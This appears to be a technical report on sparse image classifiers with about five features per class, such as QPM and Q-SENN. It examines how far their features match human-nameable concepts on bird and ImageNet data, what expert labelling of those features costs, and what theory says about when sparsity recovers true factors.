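# Matching the Features of Sparse Image Classifiers to Human Concepts, and How Far Expert Labelling Scales

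## Features, concepts and what it means for them to match

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or aircraft models. The accurate ones are deep neural networks, and people generally cannot follow how such a network arrives at a class. Some researchers therefore build classifiers that score each class from about five measurements, drawn from a shared pool of about fifty, so that a person can go through all of them. This helps only if the measurements mean something to that person. For example, anyone with a field guide can check a classifier that identifies the Bronzed Cowbird by its red eye, but nobody can check one that uses a measurement known only as "feature 31". This report covers whether such measurements correspond to things people can name, how experts help to establish that, and how much work it takes as classifiers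 grow.

### From photograph to class score

These networks have two parts. The first, the feature extractor or backbone, turns the image into a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid over the image, and each cell holds a number for how strongly a learned pattern is active in that patch. The average over a map's cells is one feature. The same map can also be enlarged and overlaid on the image in colour as a heatmap, which shows where the activation came from.

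The decision layer comes last. It multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, once for each class:

score of class *c* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *f*'s are the features, the *w*'s are that class's weights and *b* is a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it. ResNet-50, a standard extractor, produces 2,048 features, and an ordinary decision layer feeds all of them into every class. With 200 bird species, that makes 409,600 weights. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), first presented at a 2022 workshop, cut the pool to 50 features and used an average of five per class, which leaves 1,000 weights. The resulting SLDD-Model, short for "sparse low-dimensional decision", was made by selecting existing features and retraining the network around them. The figure of five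 is based on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.0% on birds, and from 76.1% to 72.8% on ImageNet, a collection of 1,000 varied classes.

Using only five features per class keeps each explanation short, and the limit of 50 features in total forces classes to share them. With 200 species, each feature is used by 20 species on average, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, by 100.

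### One decision by hand

The arithmetic is easiest to see in *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), a later model from the same group at Leibniz University Hannover. It restricts every weight to 0 or 1 and drops the constant, so a class's score is the sum of its five features. For example, two dark songbirds, the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird, share four features, and the one that distinguishes the Bronzed Cowbird falls on its red eye.

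Here is the same comparison with only three features, two per class. The red eye feature comes from the real model, but the other two features and all the activations are invented.

| Feature | Activation in the photograph | Weight for Bronzed Cowbird | Weight for Shiny Cowbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| red eye | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| dark body | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| slim bill | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The Bronzed Cowbird scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and the Shiny Cowbird 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the model answers Bronzed. The dark body adds the same amount to both scores, so the whole margin comes from the eye and the bill. In a photograph of another Bronzed Cowbird with its eye out of view, the activations might be 0.1 for the eye, 0.8 for the body and 0.3 for the bill. Bronzed would then score 0.9 and Shiny 1.1, and the model would wrongly answer Shiny. A person who knew the features could have foreseen this error. Norrenbrock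 and colleagues show real errors of this kind, including a Doberman that their model classified as a Rottweiler because the head was missing from the picture.

But the sums would be the same if the first row were labelled "feature 1". A person added the words "red eye" after training, and the explanation is useful only if they describe the feature correctly.

### Concepts, attributes and two ways to miss them

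In this report, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in images, such as a red eye, a needle-shaped bill or four engines. An attribute is a concept that annotators have marked as present or absent in a dataset's images. Most concepts are not attributes of any dataset. A feature's alignment is how closely its activation follows the presence of one concept, and does not refer to the goals of AI systems. Grounding is the looser property that features can be matched to some human concept, annotated or not. It is much harder to measure, and the QPM paper does not measure it, on the grounds that this would require a dataset of every concept a network might have learned.

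A feature can fail by being a class detector, meaning that it responds to one whole class and not to a property that several classes share. Saying "This is a Doberman because the Doberman feature is high" explains nothing. In *Q-SENN*, the group's second model, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) compare two public sets of ResNet-50 weights, both trained on ImageNet. A sparse decision layer on the newer set reaches 66% accuracy with an average of 1.1 features per class, while one on the older set needs 4.7 features per class to reach 58%. The newer features are better for classification but nearly useless for explanation, since one of them almost amounts to the class, so the group builds on the older set. Having fewer features than classes also discourages class detectors, because a feature used for 20 species cannot stand for just one.

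But a feature shared by 20 species may be polysemantic, responding to a red eye in some of them and to something unrelated in others. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, estimated how common this is. For each feature of a trained QPM, they took the training images of the classes it serves, clustered these images by which of the network's internal units were active, and counted the clusters. They found an average of 2.58 clusters per feature on birds and 4.93 on ImageNet. To check the method, they trained models on a mixture of birds and cars. Many features served both, and the clustering separated the birds from the cars without error.

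The exact counts are less reliable than the finding that they exceed one. When the same team clustered embeddings from another network, DINOv3, they got 4.18 per feature on birds, and splitting the features had a similar practical benefit.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also distinguish polysemantic features from features that track one consistent property for which people have no word, although the two look the same to an inspector. An inspector can also mistake a polysemantic feature for a single concept. For example, a feature may combine black and brown, which the network processes as two unrelated things, and a person would readily label it "dark". Inspectors cannot settle such cases by looking at pictures alone.

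Software can also propose names for features. A vision-language model such as CLIP is trained on captioned images to represent each image and its caption as similar lists of numbers, so it can score how well any text fits any image. A phrase like "a red wing of a bird" becomes a candidate name for a feature if it scores well on the images that activate that feature most.

### The bird dataset

Nearly all attempts to measure alignment in this field use one dataset, CUB-2011. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and paid crowdworkers to annotate them. Each image has the positions of 15 body parts and a yes or no for each of 312 attributes, in 28 groups such as belly colour. The attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds, so CUB-2011 is attractive because it records, for each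 image, the properties a birdwatcher would use to tell the species apart.

The annotations are rough. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which studies classifiers that predict attributes first and then the class from them, notes that each attribute label came from a single crowdworker with no birding expertise, and that two workers might describe the same belly as "red" and "rufous". The paper therefore gives every image of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote within that species, and keeps only the 112 attributes that are then present in at least ten species. Many later studies use this reduced version.

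But the vote gives every image its species' labels, so a bird facing away from the camera is still labelled with its species' eye colour. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-level labels with the original per-image ones in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They agreed on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, and counting only labels that the workers were sure of raised this to just 84%.

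About 4% of the species labels are wrong too, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained classification. Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that some images also appear in ImageNet, on which most of these extractors were first trained.

In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the human attribute labels alone, without the photographs. The best of these classifiers named the right species 37.5% of the time, while QPM reaches 85.1% with 50 features. Part of the gap comes from annotation noise, and Saralajew and colleagues do not treat 37.5% as a strict ceiling. Still, the 50 features probably carry much information that the 312 attributes, as annotated, do not. A feature that matches no attribute may be meaningless, or it may match a concept that nobody annotated. Norrenbrock and colleagues raise the second possibility for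 the worst-matching features of Q-SENN.

### Four claims in one label

To call something "the red-eye feature" is to make several claims at once:

- The feature is easy to visualise: its heatmap falls on a small and consistent region.
- It correlates with an attribute: it is higher on images that annotators marked "red eye".
- A person can name it after looking at examples.
- The name predicts how the feature will behave on new images.

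Papers often offer evidence for one of these and let the reader assume the others. They come apart in practice.

Clean heatmaps are the weakest evidence that a feature matches a concept. In the QPM paper's comparison, PIP-Net, whose features are prototypes (learned image parts), had the sharpest and best separated heatmaps on birds, scoring 99.1% on the paper's scale against 90.1% for QPM. But it also had features that were close to being class detectors, some with 99% of their activation on a single class. A heatmap shows where a feature responds but not which property it responds to, so a heatmap confined to the head could equally come from a feature for head shape or from a feature for one species with a distinctive head.

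Correlation with an attribute is better evidence, but each species has many attributes that occur together, so a feature that tracks the head of a red-winged bird will also correlate with red wings. Saralajew and colleagues trained models to predict attributes from small image patches, which let them trace each score to the patch that produced it. With species-level labels, the scores for body, wing and tail attributes often came from the head. The features of an SLDD-Model or QPM are learned without attribute labels, so there is even less reason to assume that a feature correlated with an attribute depends on the body part in question.

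Naming by eye has a different weakness, which the SLDD paper illustrates with a feature from a model trained on aircraft. The feature's values fell into a high and a low group, and the images and heatmaps suggested "four engines". To test this, Norrenbrock and colleagues took two four-engined types for which the feature was normally high, the Airbus A340-500 and the BAe 146-300, and looked at the images with the lowest values. The four engines were not clearly visible in those images, which is consistent with the name. But they also mention that the feature might respond to propellers. The check could not rule this out because both test aircraft are jets, and the feature might respond to four engines on some planes and to propellers on others. They conclude that how far to pursue such doubts depends on the application.

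A user of the classifier needs a feature's name to predict how the feature will behave on new images. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested this for the "red eye" feature by measuring how much it rises when annotators marked a red eye. Among images of Bronzed and Shiny Cowbirds alone, it rises by almost four times its average value. The effect shrank as they added species that share fewer features with the Bronzed Cowbird, and over the whole dataset the feature lost its sensitivity to red eyes, because it responds to other things in distant species. They describe it as locally monosemantic and globally polysemantic. They call the evidence anecdotal, and it covers only one feature of one model, but this is the feature the paper showcases. The name "red eye" is useful for comparing the two cowbirds but misleading about what the feature does on a gull.

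### The problem as its authors left it

The SLDD paper matched several features to concepts, including one for needle-shaped bills, but did not match every feature. In its closing discussion, Norrenbrock and colleagues write that aligning all the features in use is "still difficult", though more feasible than with an ordinary network. They say it is difficult because a single feature can refer to several things and the network may spread a human concept over many features.

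A class has a complete explanation in words only if all of its features are named. If an expert names 40 of the 50 features and each class uses five at random, only about 31% of classes will have a complete explanation. Real assignments are not random, but the calculation shows why we can learn little about the whole model from a few well-chosen examples.

The paper makes two suggestions but doesn't test them. In safety-critical fields such as medicine, an expert could align the features and follow the decisions. The problem might also be easier with a more interpretable extractor, such as the B-cos network, which has more faithful heatmaps built in. The same group's later Q-SENN paper calls manual alignment "laborious" and says that measuring interpretability for humans requires experiments with human subjects. *DINO-QPM* (2026) put the same kind of decision layer on DINO, a newer general-purpose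 extractor.

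## How classifiers with few shared features are built

All four of the Hannover group's models start from an ordinary trained network. The group cuts the network's decision layer down to a few weights per class and then retrains the feature extractor to work with the smaller layer. To make the cuts, the group uses a tool that MIT researchers developed to find faults in trained networks.

### Thinning the decision layer

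Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the feature extractor as it was and fitted a new decision layer to its features. Their algorithm, glm-saga, finds the weights *w* that minimise

prediction error + λ × [ *m* × Σ|*w*| + (1 − *m*) × ½ Σ*w*² ]

The prediction error is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. The term in brackets is a penalty on the weights, called the elastic net. λ sets the penalty's strength, and *m*, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two parts.

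The sum of absolute values is the part of the penalty that produces zeros. It grows at the same rate whether a weight is small or large, so a weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. At each step, glm-saga adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error, then moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero without going past it. If the distance is 0.05, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 0.03 becomes 0. The squared part shrinks weights in proportion to their size, which doesn't produce zeros but makes the result more stable when several features carry the same information.

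Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so glm-saga computes a series of classifiers. It starts with a λ so large that every weight is zero, then lowers λ in steps and refits each time, and weights become nonzero until the layer is dense. This series is called the regularisation path, and the user picks the classifier with the desired accuracy or number of nonzero weights. Path algorithms already existed, but the existing solvers adjusted one weight at a time and struggled at this scale to finish even for a single λ. glm-saga uses a faster gradient method and computes a full path for ImageNet in hours on one graphics processor.

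Wong and colleagues cut ImageNet classes to 20 or 30 features each with little loss of accuracy, and lay annotators predicted the sparse model's choices better than the ordinary model's. They also tested the shortcut of reading only the heaviest weights of an ordinary layer. When they kept the ten heaviest per class, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%, while the sparse one's fell from 72.2% to 69.8%. A person who reads only the top ten weights per class of an ordinary classifier therefore misses much of what decides its answers.

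With five features per class, however, this method is far less accurate than the dense networks. Norrenbrock and colleagues got 78.0% on birds and 58.0% on ImageNet at that setting. The bird model also spread its 1,000 weights over 809 features, so most features must be used for only one species, and an expert would have to name all 809.

### A pool of fifty

If a class has only five features, two that respond to the same thing waste a place. For the SLDD-Model, Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore changed the training of the dense network first. They added a term to the training loss, the feature diversity loss, which favours features that respond in different parts of the image. For each image, they rescale every feature map so that its cells add up to one. They then multiply the map by the feature's relative activation and by its share of the predicted class's weights. If *p* is the resulting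 value in a cell, the loss is

*L*(div) = − Σ over cells of (the largest *p* in that cell across all features)

Suppose the grid had only two cells, and two equally important features each had 0.9 of their map in one cell and 0.1 in the other. If both features peak in the same cell, the largest values in the two cells are 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss is −1.0. If they peak in different cells, the largest value in each cell is 0.9, and the loss is −1.8. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the features to peak in different cells.

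A five-feature layer cut from the trained bird network scored 81.7% with this term and 79.5% without it. But the term depends only on location, so it penalises a network for having separate features for a wing's colour and its shape, which are different concepts in the same place.

The next step picks 50 of the 2,048 features. Norrenbrock and colleagues modified glm-saga so that it keeps or drops all of a feature's weights together. They lower λ until one new feature enters, add it to the pool, and start again until the pool holds 50. Each selected feature keeps whatever meaning it already had, which would not be the case if they compressed the 2,048 features into 50 mixtures. They then run ordinary glm-saga on the pool to get a decision layer with an average of five weights per class.

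Finally, they freeze this layer and retrain the feature extractor beneath it, so that the features adapt to the classes that now depend on them. This fine-tuning raised accuracy from 81.7% to 84.0% on birds and from 44.8% to 72.8% on ImageNet. Most of the finished model's ability on ImageNet therefore depends on features that changed after they were selected. Fine-tuning undoes some of the benefit of selecting existing features, and an expert should name the features only after it is finished.

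### Why the pool is smaller than the number of classes

A network with 2,048 features and 200 species has enough features for each species to have ten of its own. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this, since a feature that responds to only one species helps the network recognise it. With only 50 features, species have to share, and the frozen layer fixes which 20 or so species use each feature. If one feature responded only to the Bronzed Cowbird, the other 19 species that use it would each have four working features instead of five. Errors on their images would then train the feature to respond to them too, and the simplest way for it to do that is to respond to something all 20 species have in common.

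Sharing a small set of features lowers accuracy. When Norrenbrock and colleagues let the SLDD-Model use all 2,048 features, still with five per class, its accuracy on ImageNet was 76.7%, slightly higher than the dense network's and 3.9 points higher than with 50 features. Part of the 3.9-point gap presumably comes from features that are each used for only one class, since the group found many of these in its unrestricted models for finer-grained datasets.

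A shared feature can still be polysemantic, because the training error requires it to respond to all 20 species, but not to the same thing in each.

Another problem with the SLDD-Model is that its weights can take any value, so it can use a feature shared by two species to tell them apart. Suppose a feature has a weight of 3.0 for the Bronzed Cowbird and 0.5 for the Shiny Cowbird. Each extra unit of activation then raises the Bronzed Cowbird's score by 2.5 more than the Shiny Cowbird's. Training will push the feature towards whatever is peculiar to the Bronzed Cowbird, even though it is supposed to describe something both species share.

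### Weights of one size, assigned repeatedly

Q-SENN closes this loophole by making all non-zero weights the same size. Norrenbrock and colleagues take the least penalised classifier on the regularisation path, keep the 1,000 largest weights (five per species on average) and set the rest to zero. They then replace each remaining weight with +α or −α according to its sign, where α is the average size of the remaining weights. Each feature therefore counts for a class, against it or not at all. If both cowbirds have +α for a feature, a higher activation adds the same amount to both scores, so the feature cannot separate the two species.

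The group found that the strongest feature accounts for 46.9% of an average decision on birds in the SLDD-Model and 30.0% in Q-SENN. With five equally strong features, each would account for 20%.

Q-SENN also repeats the assignment of features to classes. The SLDD-Model makes this assignment once, based on the dense network's features, so if that network relied on a misleading cue, such as the water behind a seabird, the frozen layer preserves the mistake. Q-SENN has four rounds, each of which refits the layer, reduces its weights to ±α and fine-tunes the features. The features are meant to become more general in each round because they have to serve many classes. A weight that depended on an accident of the training photographs then no longer improves the predictions, and the next fit drops it. In a run of eight rounds, fewer weights changed each time, and most of the change came in the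 first four.

### A test with the wrong backgrounds

The TravelingBirds dataset, from the work on concept bottleneck models, can be used to test this idea. It consists of the CUB-2011 birds pasted onto photographs of places. In the training set, each species always appears in front of the same type of place. In the test set, the type of place is random, so a classifier that learned the backgrounds will fail.

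Norrenbrock and colleagues trained three feature extractors on it, with these accuracies in percent:

| Feature extractor | Dense | SLDD-Model | Q-SENN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.4 | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.1 | 56.1 | 59.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 47.9 | 51.9 | 50.5 |

The dense ResNet-50 had scored 86.7% on the normal photographs, so it lost more than half of its accuracy. Q-SENN's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 67.3%.

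A sparse layer alone does not help. When Norrenbrock and colleagues used glm-saga to fit a layer with five features per class on the dense network, without fine-tuning, the model scored 36.0%. A concept bottleneck model scored only 36.9%, even though it learned from human attribute labels. Most of the improvement therefore comes from fine-tuning the features under a small shared layer, which the SLDD-Model already does. They attribute the improvement to limited capacity, since a model with so few features and weights cannot store a background for every species. Sparser versions of Q-SENN also did better on this dataset, though they do slightly worse on normal photographs.

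The repeated rounds improve robustness a little more. Q-SENN scored 63.9% with a single round. With four rounds but weights of any size, it scored 70.0%, so making the weights equal reduces robustness somewhat here. The benefit depends heavily on the extractor. With Inception-v3, Q-SENN was only 2.6 points better than the dense network and slightly worse than the SLDD-Model.

A good score on TravelingBirds makes it less likely that a feature an inspector has called "webbed feet" actually detects water, though it does not show that the features match named concepts.

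### Choosing and assigning in one step

Q-SENN's class descriptions are still awkward to compare. Classes have different numbers of features, some with negative weights, and each class adds its own constant. On ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues found nine pairs of classes whose Q-SENN weights were more than 99% similar. Because the weights all have the same size, those in each pair were in practice identical. Only the constants then differ, so the class with the larger constant gets the higher score on every image.

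The method for choosing features is also short-sighted, as it adds them one at a time and never reconsiders. QPM, short for Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, replaces it with a single optimisation problem. The variable *s*(*d*) is 1 if feature *d* joins the pool and 0 otherwise. The variable *w*(*c*,*d*) is 1 if class *c* uses feature *d*. With 2,048 features and 200 species, there are 411,648 such variables. A solver sets them all so as to maximise

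Σ *a*(*c*,*d*) *w*(*c*,*d*) *s*(*d*) − Σ *r*(*d*,*e*) *s*(*d*) *s*(*e*) + Σ *b*(*d*) *s*(*d*)

- The first sum is the similarity term. *a*(*c*,*d*) is the correlation, across the training images, between the activation of feature *d* and whether the image belongs to class *c*.
- The second sum is a charge for redundancy. *r*(*d*,*e*) is high if features *d* and *e* correlate with the same classes.
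- The third sum favours local features. *b*(*d*) is high if the activation of feature *d* concentrates in a small part of the image.

The problem is called quadratic because the first two sums multiply variables with each other. The solution must also have a pool of exactly 50 features, with each class using exactly five of them and no two classes sharing more than four. The last condition prevents classes from having identical codes but leaves plenty of choice, because there are 2,118,760 ways to pick five features from 50.

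This invented example omits the locality term and shows how the other terms work together. The solver must choose three of four candidate features and assign two to each cowbird. The table shows the correlations *a*. Choosing both the dark body and the dark wing, which are nearly redundant, incurs a penalty of 0.3.

| Candidate feature | Bronzed Cowbird | Shiny Cowbird |
|---|---|---|
| red eye | 0.6 | 0.0 |
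| dark body | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dark wing | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| slim bill | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On similarity alone, the best pool is red eye, dark body and dark wing. The Bronzed is assigned the eye and the body (1.1) and the Shiny is assigned the body and the wing (1.0), for a total of 2.1. The redundancy penalty reduces this to 1.8, so a pool of red eye, dark body and slim bill is better, at 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0. In a pool without the red eye, the dark body and the dark wing would fit both species best, but two species can't have identical codes.

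Something similar presumably happened to the cowbirds in the real model. The two species look so alike that mostly the same features correlate with both, and the model assigned them four features in common. During fine-tuning, only the features they do not share could distinguish them, and the Bronzed Cowbird's came to detect its red eye, although the network had no labels for eyes. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that birdwatchers tell the two species apart by the same mark.

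The exact problem is too large to solve, so the group first runs the solver with only one constraint, the total of 1,000 assignments. A program then finds classes that have too few features or the same code as another class, adds constraints for those classes alone and runs the solver again. The solver usually takes less than four hours for birds and about eleven for ImageNet. As a check, the group also spent three days on the problem without this shortcut. The sum rose by 0.5%, but the resulting models were 0.1 points less accurate, so the shortcut does not appear to reduce accuracy.

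The term against redundancy raises accuracy more than the other extra term does. The model scores 84.6% on birds with neither term, 85.0% with the redundancy term and 85.1% with both. Requiring exactly five features per class raises accuracy more than either term. When the group let the number vary around an average of five, accuracy was 84.3%.

The *b* values can also express other preferences. Someone who notices that a model relies on backgrounds can set *b* to favour features that peak far from the image edges. This raised accuracy on uncropped TravelingBirds images from 64.7% to 68.9% and lowered it on the normal photographs from 82.9% to 82.4%. An expert can influence the choice of features before fine-tuning, but only through a property that a computer can calculate for all 2,048 of them.

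### Making similar classes differ by one feature

In QPM, only 26 of the 19,900 possible pairs of species shared four of their five features, as the two cowbirds do. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) requires such pairs. It measures how similar two classes are by comparing their correlations *a* with all the features, and selects the most similar pairs, 100 for the 200 species. Each of these pairs must share exactly four features, rather than at most four. Once the solver has found a first solution, it can choose which pairs share four features, as long as at least 100 do. The finished bird model had 120 such pairs.

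Requiring still more pairs forces dissimilar species into almost the same code, and accuracy starts to fall. The group did not impose the requirement on ImageNet because 1,000 classes sharing 50 features already produced more such pairs than it would have required.

CHiQPM also stops missing features from lowering a class's score. The earlier models rescale each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a rare feature has an average of 0.1 and a common one an average of 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. When neither is present in an image, the rare one contributes −0.5 to the score and the common one −2. A person reading a class's list of five features could not guess that lacking the common one lowers the score more. CHiQPM applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a missing feature always contributes nothing.

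The requirement for similar pairs creates a new problem during fine-tuning, because features that similar classes share receive a much weaker training signal. On a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, the gradient for one of that species' features equals the summed probabilities of all the classes that use the feature, minus 1. A negative gradient means that training raises the feature, and a larger magnitude means a stronger effect. Suppose the model gives the Bronzed Cowbird a probability of 0.70, the Shiny Cowbird 0.299 and all other species 0.001 together. If we ignore the other species, the gradient for the Bronzed Cowbird's red-eye feature is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30. For a feature that both cowbirds use, it is 0.70 + 0.299 − 1 = −0.001, which is 300 times weaker. Norrenbrock and colleagues put the ratio at about 4,000 for activations typical of the bird dataset.

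Training therefore relies almost entirely on the red-eye feature to separate the two classes. The feature's activation rises for anything that marks a Bronzed Cowbird, whether or not a red eye is visible, so it drifts towards detecting the class rather than the eye. Classes that differ in few features are easy to compare, but those features become less reliable as signs of a particular trait.

The group's remedy is another term in the training loss, the Feature Grounding Loss:

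*L*(feat) = − (average activation of the correct class's features − average activation of all other features) / largest activation

The loss term raises all five features of the correct class equally and lowers the other 45. It includes a division that prevents the network from reducing the loss by making every activation larger. With the term, an average of 22.3% of the features are active on a test image, compared with 39.9% without it, and accuracy stays at 85.3%. The features also follow the annotated attributes more closely.

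But the loss depends on the species label, not on what is visible, so it raises the red-eye feature even when the eye is hidden in a training photograph. A single test photograph shown by the group gives some evidence that the harm is limited. In a smaller CHiQPM, with three features per class from a pool of 30, the red eye again separates the two cowbirds, and the feature correctly stays close to zero for a Bronzed Cowbird whose eye is pale and hard to see. In such cases CHiQPM can return a set of classes that share the most active features, here several black birds, and the user can calibrate the sets to a chosen error rate.

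### Accuracy and cost

In the group's own comparison with ResNet-50, the models reach these accuracies in percent:

| Model | Weights | Features per class | Features in use (birds) | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | any value | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6 | 76.1 |
| glm-saga alone | any value | 5 | 809 | 78.0 | 58.0 |
| SLDD-Model | any value | 5 on average | 50 | 84.5 | 72.7 |
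| Q-SENN | −α, 0, +α | 5 on average | 50 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 0, 1 | exactly 5 | 50 | 85.1 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 0, 1 | exactly 5 | 50 | 85.3 | 75.3 |

The group used the dataset's annotations to crop each photograph to the bird for both training and testing, which is why the bird figures differ slightly from those in the earlier papers. On uncropped photographs, Norrenbrock and colleagues got 84.2% for the dense network and 82.9% for QPM, about the same gap as on the cropped ones.

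Repeated runs of QPM on birds vary by about 0.3 points, so CHiQPM's lead of 0.2 points is little evidence that it is more accurate. Its advantage on birds is the larger number of comparable pairs. On ImageNet, it cut the gap to the dense network from 1.9 points to 0.8. This improvement must come from the ReLU, the new loss or the longer fine-tuning (70 passes through the data, compared with 40 for QPM), because the group did not apply the requirement for similar pairs there.

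Building a CHiQPM takes about 7.6 hours of computing for birds and about 116 hours for ImageNet. Norrenbrock and colleagues also found that the correlation between a selected feature before and after fine-tuning averages 0.86 for QPM and 0.78 for CHiQPM. A name that fits a feature in the original network may therefore not fit it in the finished classifier, so anyone who retrains the classifier has to check the names again.

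The solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the pool, which limits how many features this method can handle. On birds, enlarging the pool beyond 50 features barely improved accuracy, so the limit has not mattered yet. It could matter for a dataset with many more concepts to tell apart, where a larger pool would also give an expert more features to name.

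## What theory says about when a feature must match a concept

During training, the network receives images, class labels and a limit on the number of weights. No step refers to a concept, and people look for concepts in the trained network. Whether they should expect to find any depends on how tightly the labels and the limit restrict what a feature can be, which mathematicians can work out for simplified cases.

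### Two concepts on rotated axes

Suppose there are only two concepts, a red eye and a dark body, and two classes, red-eyed birds and dark-bodied birds. A bird can belong to both classes, so the classifier gives a separate yes or no for each. A network with one feature per concept needs only one weight per class.

Now plot each photograph as a point, with the red eye on one axis and the dark body on the other, and turn the axes by 45 degrees. The points stay where they are, but their coordinates change. A different network might use the new coordinates as its features:

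*u* = 0.71 × red eye + 0.71 × dark body

*v* = 0.71 × dark body − 0.71 × red eye

| Bird | Red eye | Dark body | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red eye, pale body | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| brown eye, dark body | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| red eye, dark body | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| brown eye, pale body | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither *u* nor *v* matches a concept, but a dense decision layer can undo the rotation. The sum 0.71*u* − 0.71*v* is 1 for both birds with a red eye and 0 for the other two, and 0.71*u* + 0.71*v* does the same for the dark body. The two networks therefore give identical scores for every photograph, so they have the same accuracy on any test.

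The rotated network fails if each class can use only one weight. If the red-eye class uses *u* alone, the pale bird with a red eye and the dark bird with a brown eye both have 0.71, so they get the same answer whatever the weight and threshold. If it uses *v* alone, the same happens to the bird with both properties and the bird with neither, which both have 0.

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that whenever one set of features is a reversible linear mixture of another, the best-fitting dense layers on the two sets make the same predictions. Penalising large weights does not necessarily change this. In the penalty that glm-saga uses, the squared part is the same for both networks, since 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1². Only the sum of absolute values is larger for the rotated network, at 1.41 instead of 1.

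They also simulated a case with 100 features, of which only five mattered. With 25 training examples, a layer with the absolute-value penalty explained more than half of the variation in new data if the features were unmixed, and almost none if they were rotated. The layer needed 50 examples to reach its best performance with unmixed features and 150 with rotated ones, after which the difference disappeared. Unmixed features therefore improve accuracy only when data are scarce and few features matter.

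Sparsity favours whichever features give the classes the shortest descriptions, and these are human concepts only if the classes are simple in human terms. If the task were to score birds by red eye plus dark body, for example, *u* alone would be enough, and the rotated network would be the sparser one.

### What images alone cannot settle

Researchers call features disentangled if each follows one underlying factor of the images, so that changing one factor changes one feature. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee such features from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

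Locatello and colleagues proved that two or more statistically independent factors can be recombined in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the new factors as a group have exactly the same distribution as the old. Both sets of factors could then produce the same images with the same frequencies, so the images alone can't show which set is the real one. The easiest case to picture is two independent quantities that follow the same bell curve. Plotted together, they form a round cloud, which looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees. The theorem also covers clouds that are not round, such as a uniformly filled square. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one.

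The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of images, but a method can still succeed if its built-in assumptions suit the images. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with known factors. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, reports that the usual scores for disentanglement do not always agree.

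This theorem applies only to feature extractors trained without labels. It does not cover the SLDD-Model and its successors, because they also learn from class labels, which carry extra information.

### What sparse classifiers can guarantee

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that labels can be enough if many sparse classifiers share the same features. They assume that a set of true features generates the labels for many tasks. A task here is a labelled dataset with its own decision layer, and it depends on only some of the true features. One network learns features for all the tasks together, and each decision layer may use no more features than its task really depends on. If the network then fits the data perfectly, its features equal the true ones up to order and scale, provided that these conditions hold:

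- There are infinitely many tasks, with unlimited data for each.
- The probabilities of the labels determine the scores exactly.
- No true feature is a fixed weighted sum of the others, and there are at least as many linearly independent sets of weights as there are features.
- Among tasks that use the same features, the weights vary so freely that a mixture of features practically never cancels out by chance.
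- For every true feature, the tasks that do not use it together use all the others.

The true features may be correlated. This matters for birds because properties such as eye colour and body colour are unlikely to be independent across species.

The proof extends the rotation example. The conditions on the labels, features and weights ensure that the learned features are at worst linear mixtures of the true ones. If recovering the dark body takes both its own learned feature and some of the red-eye feature, then any task that depends on the dark body but not on the red eye needs one more feature than it is allowed. The last condition ensures that such a task exists for every pair of features, and the condition on varied weights ensures that the extra feature's contribution does not cancel out.

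The team tested the idea on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated scenes with six factors, such as the colour of the wall and the size of an object. Each task used a random selection of the factors and had only 50 images, but the number of tasks was unlimited. The average correlation between the true factors and the learned features that matched them best was 0.63 without a penalty and 0.99 with the absolute-value penalty. When the factors were strongly correlated with each other, it was still 0.96.

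They also tested what happens when the last condition fails. When factors appeared in tasks only in fixed pairs, the match remained reasonably good. When every task used all six factors, the absolute-value penalty did worse than the squared one.

These results are for the best penalty strength, which the team could find only because they knew the true factors. They point out that accuracy on new images doesn't indicate the right strength, because mixed features can predict equally well. Someone training a bird classifier also has to choose a strength, but without knowing the true factors.

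### Birds and aircraft against the conditions

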